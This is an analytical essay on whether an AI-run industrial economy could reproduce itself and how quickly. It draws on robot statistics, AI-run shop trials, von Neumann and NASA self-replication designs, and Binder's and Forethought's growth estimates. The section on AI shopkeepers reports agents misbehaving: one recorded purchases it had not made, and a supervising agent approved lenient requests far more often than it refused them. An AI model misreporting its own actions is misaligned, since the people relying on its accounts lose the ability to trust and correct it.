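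### Thirty days without anyone in the building

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and factory controllers, has come closest to having both. Since 2001 it has run a plant where robots help build other robots, about 50 a day by early accounts. The machines can work for up to 30 days without supervision, so the company could turn off the lights and heating.

Thirty days is a demanding target. If any fault that needs a person stops the whole line, then to have a 90 percent chance of getting through the month, the line must average nine months or so between such faults. If it has 20 machines in a row, each must average more than 15 years between such faults. Factories avoid needing such reliable machines by putting machines side by side, so that a broken one stops only its own output until someone arrives, and by keeping spare tools and stocks of half-finished parts.

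Unattended production suits narrow, stable products because engineers have to foresee almost everything that could go wrong. Suppose they need 200 hours, at $100 an hour, to program and test an automated cell for one part. Over a million parts, this work adds two cents to the cost of each. Over 500 parts, it adds $40 each, and a person with simple tools is probably cheaper. A general AI could do the programming and testing itself. If that made the work a hundred times cheaper, it would add only 40 cents a part to the run of 500, and companies could automate many products they now make by hand.

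FANUC's plant is good evidence that machines can run production for weeks, but it provides little evidence about whether they could run a factory through a change of product. People designed the robots, the parts and the plant, and they return to do maintenance.

### Tesla's retreat in 2018

Tesla tried to automate production of a new and changing product, its Model 3 car. It built a highly automated line in Fremont, California, and then missed its production targets. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told CBS in April 2018 that Tesla had removed a complex network of conveyor belts that had not worked. A few days later, he wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that the mistake was his.

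Tesla used one robot to place fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. Musk told investors that it was incredibly hard to make the machine work, because hands are much better than grippers at picking up fluff. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and stopped fitting them. In June the company set up another assembly line in a tent beside the factory, where workers did much more by hand, and by the end of the month it had made 5,000 Model 3s in a week.

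A robot with today's vision might well be able to place the mats, so Tesla's case is weak evidence about what robots can do now. It is better evidence about planning, because Tesla had automated the process before finding out which steps mattered. Even a robot that placed the mats perfectly would have kept fitting parts that the car didn't need. People could remove steps and rearrange the work faster than engineers could rebuild the machinery.

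An AI planner might avoid this mistake by checking whether each part is needed before automating it. It would need to test real cars, or have a simulation good enough to predict how they sound, and it would need the authority to overrule whoever asked for the part.

### Robots shipped and work done

Most robots in factories today are arms that repeat programmed movements. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. At that rate the number would double in eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, but the total rose by about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics. According to the IFR, factories have on average 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees.

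China's manufacturing industry has around 2 million robots, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Under its latest five-year plan, China aims to direct AI research towards physical applications, with robots as a main driver of growth.

Humanoid robots add little to these totals. Counterpoint, a market research firm, estimated that customers installed about 16,000 in 2025, more than four fifths of them in China. Their main uses included research and collecting training data. A robot that folds shirts only to produce training data counts as an installation but contributes little to economic output.

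The Chinese company UBTECH makes its Walker S2 humanoid robot in Liuzhou and built the thousandth there in December 2025. The following month the company's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the *Financial Times* that the robots were 30 to 50 percent as productive as people, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality.

Figure has published one of the few counts of work done by humanoid robots. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours of running time during 2025. That is about 72 parts an hour, and the hours equal about seven months of one person's full-time work. The trial, which lasted most of a year, shows that a humanoid can do a real factory job, though the job was a single repeated task.

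Slow robots can still be useful because they can work longer hours than people. A robot that works at 40 percent of a person's pace does as much in 20 hours as the person does in eight. The cost of its work depends on the robot's price, how long it lasts and how often someone has to help it. Manufacturers publish little about any of these.

Production of humanoid robots could soon grow much faster than the measured amount of useful work they do. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla started "early production" of its Optimus humanoid at Fremont in the autumn and has installed most of a line that could make a million a year. At that rate, Tesla alone would make more robots in a year than all the world's factories installed in 2025. Musk expects it to take a year or longer to reach that rate, with the first deliveries to customers in 2027.

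Customers are moving more cautiously. In November, the warehouse operator GXO and the robot maker Apptronik announced a plan to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that trials will begin in 2027 and that the larger rollout will go ahead only if the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operation. Even 1,000 robots would equal less than 1 percent of GXO's workforce. According to The Robot Report, the International Federation of Robotics says humanoids need human-level dexterity and productivity to fill gaps in the workforce.

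### AI as a shopkeeper

The best-documented trials of AI as a manager have been in shops, where the work includes purchasing, scheduling and recovering from mistakes, but not manufacturing. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month as part of the company's *Project Vend*. The store lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

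The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers up to December, used newer models and better tools. The agent could now browse suppliers' websites, track customers and see what it had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a rule that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its quotes became higher and its delivery times longer, but both were now realistic.

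Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids it. A manufacturer that used copies of one AI for buying, production and auditing could have the same shared blind spots, at much greater cost.

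Andon Labs, the start-up that ran these trials with Anthropic, has since moved on to larger businesses. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson as doubting that people could do much better with the vending machine. The agents did worse when more happened at once. About 25 *Fortune* journalists tested one by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before.

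Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. Andon Labs gave Luna a three-year lease, $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. After four months it was down $62,000, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. Rent, at $7,500 a month, accounts for less than half of that. New shops often lose money, so the loss alone doesn't show that a person would have done better.

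*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee at the store Luna managed who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, and acted on it only after Andon Labs told it to search its records and reconsider whether the employee was suitable. Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

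*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes another agent, which ordered 120 eggs for a café kitchen with no stove. The agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches.

Newer models have not yet turned a profit in Andon Labs' hardest test. On November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The models ran the businesses for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports 12 sales in total and a loss at every business.

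| Model | Sales from five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Seventy-seven hours is too short to judge a business. Astra ranked first because it did the least and spent little, even though Fable made nearly all the sales.

A factory might be easier for an AI to manage than a shop. It keeps a parts list for every product, written procedures for most tasks and a record of each machine's output, so a planning system could check that the plant has the equipment to use a material before ordering it. The system also wouldn't have to handle customers asking for discounts on the production line. But a factory manager has to track hundreds of things at once, and these agents did worst at that kind of work. Forgetting to order one bearing can stop a line that makes thousands of motors a day.

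Petersson thinks AI could replace the people at a company like Walmart in about two years, and in health care in about five. He has spent more time than almost anyone watching AI run businesses, but he also has an interest in promoting the idea, and experience at his own shops suggests that AI's memory and attention to physical circumstances must improve a good deal first.

### AI in the laboratory

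AI has done better at directing experiments than at running shops. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a trial in which GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of the protein was 40 percent below the previous best. People mainly prepared and loaded the materials.

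The result covers one protein and one way of making it. The laboratory also has advantages that a factory lacks. Its robots handle standard plates with many small wells, a machine can measure every result, and a bad mixture wastes only a drop of liquid. If each of 36,000 trials took ten minutes on a line that makes motors, they would take 250 days of production. To improve a running factory, an AI would have to learn from far fewer trials or do most of them in simulation.

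Automatic measurement can also go wrong. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, where software chose recipes and robots mixed and heated powders, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They found that the automatic analysis of X-ray patterns was unreliable, and that many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed. The robots had worked with little help, but the software could not reliably identify what they had made. The same mistake in a motor factory would let thousands of faulty motors pass inspection.

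### People working under AI direction

Since capable robots are scarce, an AI that could plan production well would at first have to direct people. Forethought calls this stage AI-directed human labour, and it could begin early because it requires only that AI's cognitive skills improve. AI systems would advise each worker, redesign whole processes and coordinate people on complicated projects. Office workers replaced by AI could move into physical work.

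Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, once. The estimate is the product of three factors, rounded down from 12:

- workers become twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average;
- organisations become three times as productive, because top firms produce about three times the average;
- the number of manual workers doubles.

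Advice can close only the part of the productivity gap between workers that comes from knowledge. It doesn't make people stronger or more willing, and on many production lines the machines set the pace. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support staff resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour when an AI system gave them suggestions based partly on the habits of their best colleagues. Newer workers gained about 30 percent, while the most experienced gained very little. Better AI would presumably do more, but doubling output would require a gain several times the average in that study.

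The factor for organisations is the least certain. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th from the same labour, machines and materials, and about 1.4 times as much as a plant in the middle. A threefold gap probably includes the effects of better equipment, more skilled staff or higher prices, none of which an AI manager could supply at once. In India and China, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was more than fivefold, so good management could achieve more there. But when Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile plants free management consulting, productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year.

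Forethought partly avoids counting the same gain twice by comparing workers within the same firm. Some overlap remains because top firms are also better at hiring and training good workers.

Doubling the number of manual workers is plausible in rich countries, where most people don't do manual work, but the new workers would have to share the existing machines. The factors for better workers and more workers together increase labour fourfold. Economists often assume that output rises with labour to the power of about 0.6 when nothing else changes, so fourfold labour gives only 2.3 times the output. If factories also doubled their machines' running hours by adding a night shift, the gain would be about threefold. The table combines these figures with the two estimates for organisations.

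| What the machines allow | Organisations 3x better | Organisations 1.4x better |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises in step with labour | 12x | 5.6x |
| Same machines, running twice the hours | 9.1x | 4.2x |
| Same machines, same hours | 6.9x | 3.2x |

Forethought's tenfold gain without new machines therefore requires organisations to improve threefold, machines to run much longer hours and workers to become twice as productive. A gain of three to five times looks more likely.

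This calculation may underestimate AI because it treats today's best people and firms as the limit. No human manager can watch every worker in a factory or replan a supply chain every minute. The calculation may also overestimate how readily people would cooperate. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* mentions that the dismissal at Andon Market led some advocates to raise alarms about "robo-bosses", although it involved only one employee, whom Luna had warned for months. An AI that used people only as hands would also lose the corrections they now supply. Staff at the Stockholm café were useful partly because they knew that eggs explode.

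Output of a few chosen products could grow far more than total output. US factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, a sixteenfold rise, while the whole economy grew by about three quarters. The government achieved this with human managers, by building new plants and moving workers and materials out of other industries. An AI-directed economy could concentrate on robots, chips and power stations in the same way. It would not need to increase all production tenfold to make ten times as many robots.

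## Whether an automated economy could reproduce itself, and how fast

Wartime planners moved workers and materials out of other industries, which works only until there are no more to move. Premise 5 is about growth without that limit, in which machines make more machines, including machines that do the workers' jobs.

Forethought expects an array of machines in many factories, each making parts for other machines, that can reproduce itself as a whole, so no single robot has to copy itself. In this sense, an industrial system reproduces itself if it can make every kind of thing it consists of, from raw materials and energy, faster than those things wear out. The definition also has to specify what the system may take from outside. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) mentions a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot to complete it. Without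 a limit on outside inputs, that robot would count as reproducing itself even though nearly all the work was done elsewhere.

### Von Neumann's constructor

Some people argued that a machine could not copy itself even in principle, because it would need a description of itself to build the copy. Since the description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

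John von Neumann found a way round this. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with an arm and a tape of instructions:

1. The machine follows the tape, picks up parts, checks whether each is the one it needs and throws the others back.
2. It joins the right parts into a second machine, which has a blank tape.
3. It copies its own tape onto the blank one, this time without following the instructions.
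4. It switches the second machine on.

Von Neumann's self-copying machine builds a new machine from a description on a tape, then copies the tape for the new machine. This means the tape doesn't have to describe itself, which would require an endless series of descriptions. Living cells similarly both read and copy their DNA. Von Neumann also proved that self-copying is possible in an idealised world made of a grid of squares, each of which has 29 possible states and reacts to its neighbours.

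### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory meant to grow without a supply of ready-made parts. It would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and expand using lunar soil and sunlight. Robots would melt soil into paving slabs and dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements. Other machines, under a roof of solar cells, would cast and cut parts and assemble them into more of the same equipment.

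The group's rough estimates for the subsystems add up to between 63 and 146 tons, which is consistent with a total of 100 tons. The replication time of one year has much less support. Freitas and Gilbreath call it a "strawman", a placeholder for discussion, and the group estimated how much equipment the factory would need to meet it. The growth figures therefore assume that the factory could copy itself every year.

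They also depend on when new equipment starts work. If each factory spends a year building a complete copy, the number of factories doubles every year and reaches 512 in the tenth year. If each new machine starts work immediately and helps to build the next one, the number grows about 2.7-fold a year and reaches 12,367. Annual output is then 1.2 million tons instead of 51,000. The study's projection of about a million tons a year within ten years uses the faster case. Those ten years are working years, each of which takes two calendar years in the study's table, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the lunar night.

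### Closure and the last few percent

Closure is the share of a production system's parts, materials, energy and know-how that the system can supply for itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a strict standard for full self-replication, requiring a factory to make all its components and every tool needed to make them.

The NASA group planned to do this in stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, then make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore. Each stage requires new machines, which the system must also be able to make. To cut metal bars, for example, the robot needs a lathe. The lathe needs a motor, the motor needs copper wire, and the wire needs a machine to draw it.

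The list of parts stays finite only if each new kind of part requires, on average, less than one further kind. If the average is 0.9, a machine with 1,000 kinds of part requires a system with 10,000 kinds. At 0.99, the total is 100,000. A small error in this average can therefore greatly change the estimated size of the smallest complete system. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows the actual size.

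Rare materials cause a similar problem. The group calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every element it needed.

| What the machinery is made of | Soil per kilogram of machinery, for full closure |
|---|---|
| 18 elements, as in the lunar design | 45 kg |
| 28 elements, based on average US consumption | 1,631 kg |
| 84 elements, based on US industry | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for more than 90 percent closure. Most of the digging is for small amounts of rare elements, so a designer can greatly reduce the digging by avoiding those elements.

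Earlier studies of manufacturing in space put achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent. The rest of a factory's mass would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. If a factory imports 4 percent of its mass, each ton from Earth lets it build 25 tons of equipment. But if Earth sends only 10 tons a year, the factory can add only 250 tons a year however large it becomes, so its growth can compound only if the shipments compound too.

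Chips and bearings are hard to make because they require extreme precision. The balls in a good bearing have to be round to within a small fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre, and the machines that grind them need precision bearings of their own. Chips are even harder to make. The lunar study listed about three tons of equipment for making electronics. A single machine that prints patterns on today's most advanced chips weighs well over 100 tons, more than the whole lunar seed, and has about 100,000 parts. A modern seed would have to be far larger or use much cruder chips.

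Automating the machining of ordinary parts would not be enough for a factory to reproduce itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a 1970s Japanese government study of a factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750. The study's goals included "self-reproduction", but the factory would have made only about 2,000 different parts.

The world's industrial economy already makes all its own chips, bearings and machine tools, with people doing much of the work. Freitas and Gilbreath compare an industrialised nation to a self-replicating organism made of people and machines. If machines could do everything the people do, the whole system could reproduce without people. The existing economy is therefore the best evidence that premise 5 is possible, but it is weaker evidence about a single company or a small country, which would have to import a great deal.

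### An economy of steel and machines

Von Neumann also worked out how fast an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into production. His growth model, published in English in 1945, is easiest to follow with two industries.

Suppose that in one year a machine can make either 10 tons of steel or two new machines, and that making the two machines takes 5 tons of steel from the year before. Machines never wear out and nobody consumes anything. If more machines build machines, the total number grows faster, but fewer are left to make steel for the following year. The table gives the steel per machine at the start of the year.

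| Share of machines making steel | Growth in the number of machines | Steel made | Steel needed next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.4x | 3 tons | 8.4 tons |
| 50% | 2x | 5 tons | 5 tons |
| 70% | 1.6x | 7 tons | 2.4 tons |

If 30 percent of the machines make steel, the economy runs short of it the next year, and if 70 percent do, about two thirds of the steel goes unused. An even split can continue indefinitely, with 100 machines and 250 tons of steel becoming 200 machines and 500 tons after a year, then 400 and 1,000. Doubling every year is the fastest balanced growth this economy can achieve.

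Improving one industry helps less than we might expect. If machine builders worked twice as fast, making four machines a year from 10 tons of steel, the economy would grow only 2.24-fold a year, because more of its machines would have to make steel.

The same method works for hundreds of industries. If *g* is the growth rate, then for every product

output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + *g* × amount already in use as equipment.

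The fastest balanced growth rate is the highest *g* at which this holds for all products at once. The solution also gives the right relative size for each industry.

### Binder's calculation from US data

Binder applied this model to the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He combined them with data on each industry's buildings and equipment, and concluded that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

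The technical version, a series called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses the 398 industries with matching product data and adds one for robots and one for computing. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run as in a wartime emergency | Plants never stop |
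|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time because robots make up a small part of the economy. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 to build. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years, assuming plants run as they do now.

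Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes and lacks the workers for many more factories. In the fast-growing economy, machinery would make up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent today, and construction nearly 20 percent, compared with 5 percent. That economy could double every year without producing anything more for consumers, and in the fastest version it would produce nothing for them.

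Binder assumes that each industry, however large it becomes, uses the same materials and equipment per unit of output as the average US producer did in 2017. Binder also assumes no foreign trade, new technology or superintelligence. The only change is that robots and AI do all the work that people did, so the result depends on premise 4 being fully true, but not on the self-improvement loop.

The result does not seem to be specific to the United States. Using coarser data and assuming free labour, Binder found doubling times of 1.8 years for Germany, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for the United States. But all these estimates may overstate growth because they count equipment at its depreciated value. A ten-year-old press may have lost half its value and still stamp as many steel sheets as a new one, but adding another press would cost the full price. If most equipment is like this, the true growth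 rate could be little more than half the calculated one.

Chip production might also take longer to expand than the tables imply. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips account for only a small share of the capital, even on pessimistic assumptions, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. But a small share of the capital can still limit the growth of everything else, as with the vitamin parts on the Moon. In the model, doubling the spending doubles the number of chip plants, which is the assumption in dispute. Binder acknowledged that he had not investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. Robots might, however, be able to use older types of chip that are easier to make.

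In RAND's growth model for 2025 to 2045, AI agents have a far smaller effect, adding 3.8 percentage points to annual economic growth. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, the economy would double in about 12 years instead of 35. The two estimates could both be right about the same century, because RAND's figure is for growth in an economy that starts from today's conditions, while Binder's is the shortest possible doubling time for an industrial system that is already automated and has the best possible mix of industries.

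### The first doubling

An economy that starts with the wrong mix of industries takes time to reach that speed. Suppose the steel-and-machine economy has 100 machines but only 25 tons of steel. In the first year, there is only enough steel for five machines to build new ones, so the number of machines rises by 10 percent. The other 95 make 950 tons of steel, so the number of machines can more than double the next year.

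The United States is in a similar position, with many shops, offices and houses but little capacity to make machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest possible transition that keeps consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Power generation is the slowest of the essential industries, and Binder uses it as a proxy for the size of the whole economy. It takes 4.3 years to double if plants run as they do now, and 2.4 years if they run as in an emergency. Realistic construction delays raise the emergency figure to about four years. If half of output goes to investment and construction takes half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3.

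These times assume that a planner with perfect knowledge decides how much every industry invests. Real investors would have to guess which factories others would build, and would sometimes build too many of one kind and too few of another. On the other hand, the economy may already be shifting towards robots and chips by the time full automation is possible.

The size of the initial investment has a limited effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13 percent, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If the share is 0.1 percent, doubling takes about 12 years. The delay is only seven years, even though the investment is less than a hundredth as large, because most of the automated sector's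 growth comes from reinvesting its own output. A small group could therefore start the process, provided it could buy everything its factories could not yet make.

The number of robots would have to grow especially fast at the start. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years. According to Forethought, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Reaching 20 million in four years would mean doubling that number about every six months. Robots could not reproduce themselves that fast later on, but at this stage the rest of the economy would be building them.

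### Payback time and doubling time

Forethought used two simpler methods. One compares the value that US factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. At 2022 values, factories that add $2.6 trillion a year would take 2.1 years to produce $5.4 trillion worth of new factories. Forethought's research note gives both figures in billions, which doesn't change the ratio, but they must be in trillions because all private plant and equipment in the country is worth about $27 trillion in Binder's data.

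That is the payback time, and the doubling time can be shorter because the new factories also produce. At this rate, capital grows by about 12 percent in the first quarter. The enlarged stock grows by another 12 percent in the second, and after six quarters it has nearly doubled. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time, or 1.4 years.

This assumes that new capital starts work at once. If there is a delay of *L* years, today's new factories come from the output of a smaller economy *L* years ago. The growth rate *g* is then the solution of

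*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*),

where *r* is the value of new capital that each dollar of capital produces in a year, here 0.48. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same kind of model to explain why delays matter more when growth is fast. The table gives the doubling time for today's factories and for factories four times as productive, the most that Forethought expects from having superhuman AI run them.

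| Delay before new capacity starts work | Today's productivity | Four times the productivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 6 months | 1.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 1 year | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 2 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |

With a one-year delay, the doubling time is about two years, close to the simple payback time. With the same delay, quadrupling productivity makes growth only about two and a half times as fast.

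The ratio also leaves out wear, and the mines, power stations and railways that would have to grow along with the factories. It roughly agrees with Binder's result but doesn't independently confirm it, because Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt suggested the method to Forethought, and both calculations rely on the same official valuations of US capital.

Forethought's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could work three times as many hours and get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder uses the $30,000 robot and gets six weeks.

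Neither figure is a doubling time, because doubling the number of robots also requires factories to make them. Suppose that $20,000 of a robot's price pays for its share of a factory that lasts ten years, and the other $80,000 pays for parts and labour. The capacity to make one robot a year then costs $200,000. To double their number in one year, the robots would each have to cover $280,000 for this capacity and the new robot's parts and labour. Doubling in six months would require twice the capacity, raising the total to $480,000, but each robot would earn only $120,000 in that time. Ignoring compounding, the shortest doubling time that the robots' earnings could cover is about 13 months. If factories accounted for the whole price of a robot, it would be about two years.

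Forethought makes a rougher version of this correction and gets one to two years. It then halves the figure because AI would do the design and management work that people now charge for. Its main estimate is about a year, though the research note later describes the likely doubling time as "a few years". The longer figure seems more realistic for the early stages, when builders would still be learning to make automated factories. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years, but those industries were small enough to get their materials, workers and machines from the rest of the economy.

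### Cheaper methods and learning curves

Most faster estimates start by allowing production methods to change. In the third part of his series, Binder removes things that factories need only because people work there, such as offices and drivers' cabs. He also replaces durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because almost all of its output comes after the economy has grown so large that this output hardly matters.

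Some of the production methods that would let an automated economy grow fastest are old. Since 1947, US manufacturers have replaced workers with machines, so they now need more capital for each unit of output. If labour were free, the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's. Binder therefore lets the model combine methods from five different years, and estimates that the economy could double every four to eight months. The individual changes are plausible, but this estimate is much less certain than the one-year estimate because nobody has used these methods from different decades together.

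Forethought adds learning curves, which describe how costs fall as producers gain experience. It assumes that, across the whole economy, the cost of production halves each time output doubles three times. If robots followed this curve and cheaper robots reproduced proportionally faster, three doublings of one year each would be followed by three of six months, then three of three months. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years.

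But a learning curve measures cost, and a cheaper factory isn't necessarily quicker to build. After nine doublings on this curve, the next would take about six weeks, or about four months if new capacity always took six months to start work. Forethought also extends its curves until robots use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The doubling time falls to a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest, a sign that the extrapolation has gone far beyond the data.

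### Flies, algae and nanotechnology

Forethought uses animals as a guide to the ultimate limit on reproduction speed. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Both have brains and complicated bodies, so complexity alone does not prevent fast reproduction. But flies grow on fruit and rats on grain, which supply ready-made sugars, proteins and vitamins, something like von Neumann's sea of parts.

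Algae are a better comparison because they build themselves from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. However, they cannot generate electricity, hold a large solid shape or send energy over long distances, as Binder points out in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder estimates that thin solar panels designed to last one year instead of 25 could supply enough energy to double themselves every ten days to a month. This limit applies only to energy supply, and Binder thinks robots and chips could be slower because they have longer supply chains.

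Smaller machines might reproduce faster. A reader of the series reasoned that most industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size, and estimated that an economy of miniature machines could double in about five weeks. The reader also noted that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule.

Forethought's last stage is nanotechnology, in which machines far smaller than a cell build things from individual molecules. K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "assemblers" that would hold reactive molecules in position and join them in almost any stable arrangement, including more assemblers. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that this could not work, because a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once and there is no room for enough "fingers" to control them all. He also argued that the atoms being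 moved would stick to the fingers, which are themselves made of atoms.

Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and that living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that build proteins. Smalley answered that these machines work in water and make the materials of living things, not steel or silicon chips. Ribosomes strongly support Drexler's case by showing that programmable molecular assembly is possible. But Smalley's doubt that it could extend to nearly all materials remains reasonable, since nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

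Even a working assembler would need energy. Binder calculates that nanotechnology would still take weeks to double if it stored power and transmitted it over long distances, although he cannot rule out several days if everything happened locally. Premise 5 does not require doubling this fast. If ordinary machines doubled output every two years, output would grow about a thousandfold in 20 years.

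## What could slow or stop the physical build-out

An automated economy could take well over a year to double and still grow faster than any large economy ever has. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set the threshold for explosive growth at a 30 percent rise in world output in one year, a pace that would double output every 2.6 years. They reviewed nine reasons why AI might not bring such growth and judged most of them unlikely to prevent it. They gave about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth would occur by 2100.

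Nine obstacles that are each unlikely to block explosive growth could together be likely to block it. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance of getting past all nine would be 39 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying in this way because the obstacles are not all independent. Several depend on how far plentiful automated work can make up for scarce human work, which is unknown. If it can do so easily, those obstacles are all weak.

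In their case for growth, Erdil and Besiroglu model AI workers as a kind of equipment. At 2023 chip prices and with a mid-range estimate of how much computing a human brain does, one AI worker costs about $15,000, and output grows 30 percent a year if the economy invests about a fifth of it. If a brain does ten times as much computing, the model would not produce that growth at 2023 prices. But chip prices were halving every 2.5 years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The model leaves out the cost of robots, but Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years in adding AI workers would reduce its growth rate only slightly.

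### How long things take to build

Most of the time it takes to develop a mine or a power line comes before construction starts. The table's figure for ordinary factories comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, its figure for chip plants from the engineering firm Exyte, and its figures for power lines and mines from the International Energy Agency.

| Project | Usual time | Where most of the time goes |
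|---|---|---|
| Factory | 1–2 years | Construction, delivery of machines |
| Chip plant | 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States | Permits, site work, installing precision equipment |
| High-voltage power line | 5–15 years | Permits, rights to cross land |
| Mine | About 16 years from discovery | Exploration, studies, permits |

The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile power line from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years getting it approved and planned to build it in less than three. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. In 2024 the AI company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, and brought in mobile gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power in time.

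Automation would shorten these times unevenly. Robots could replace missing electricians and work through the night, and AI could write the environmental studies, but neither would make a court or a planning board decide sooner. Other delays come from physical processes. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength, and a wafer of advanced chips takes around three months to manufacture.

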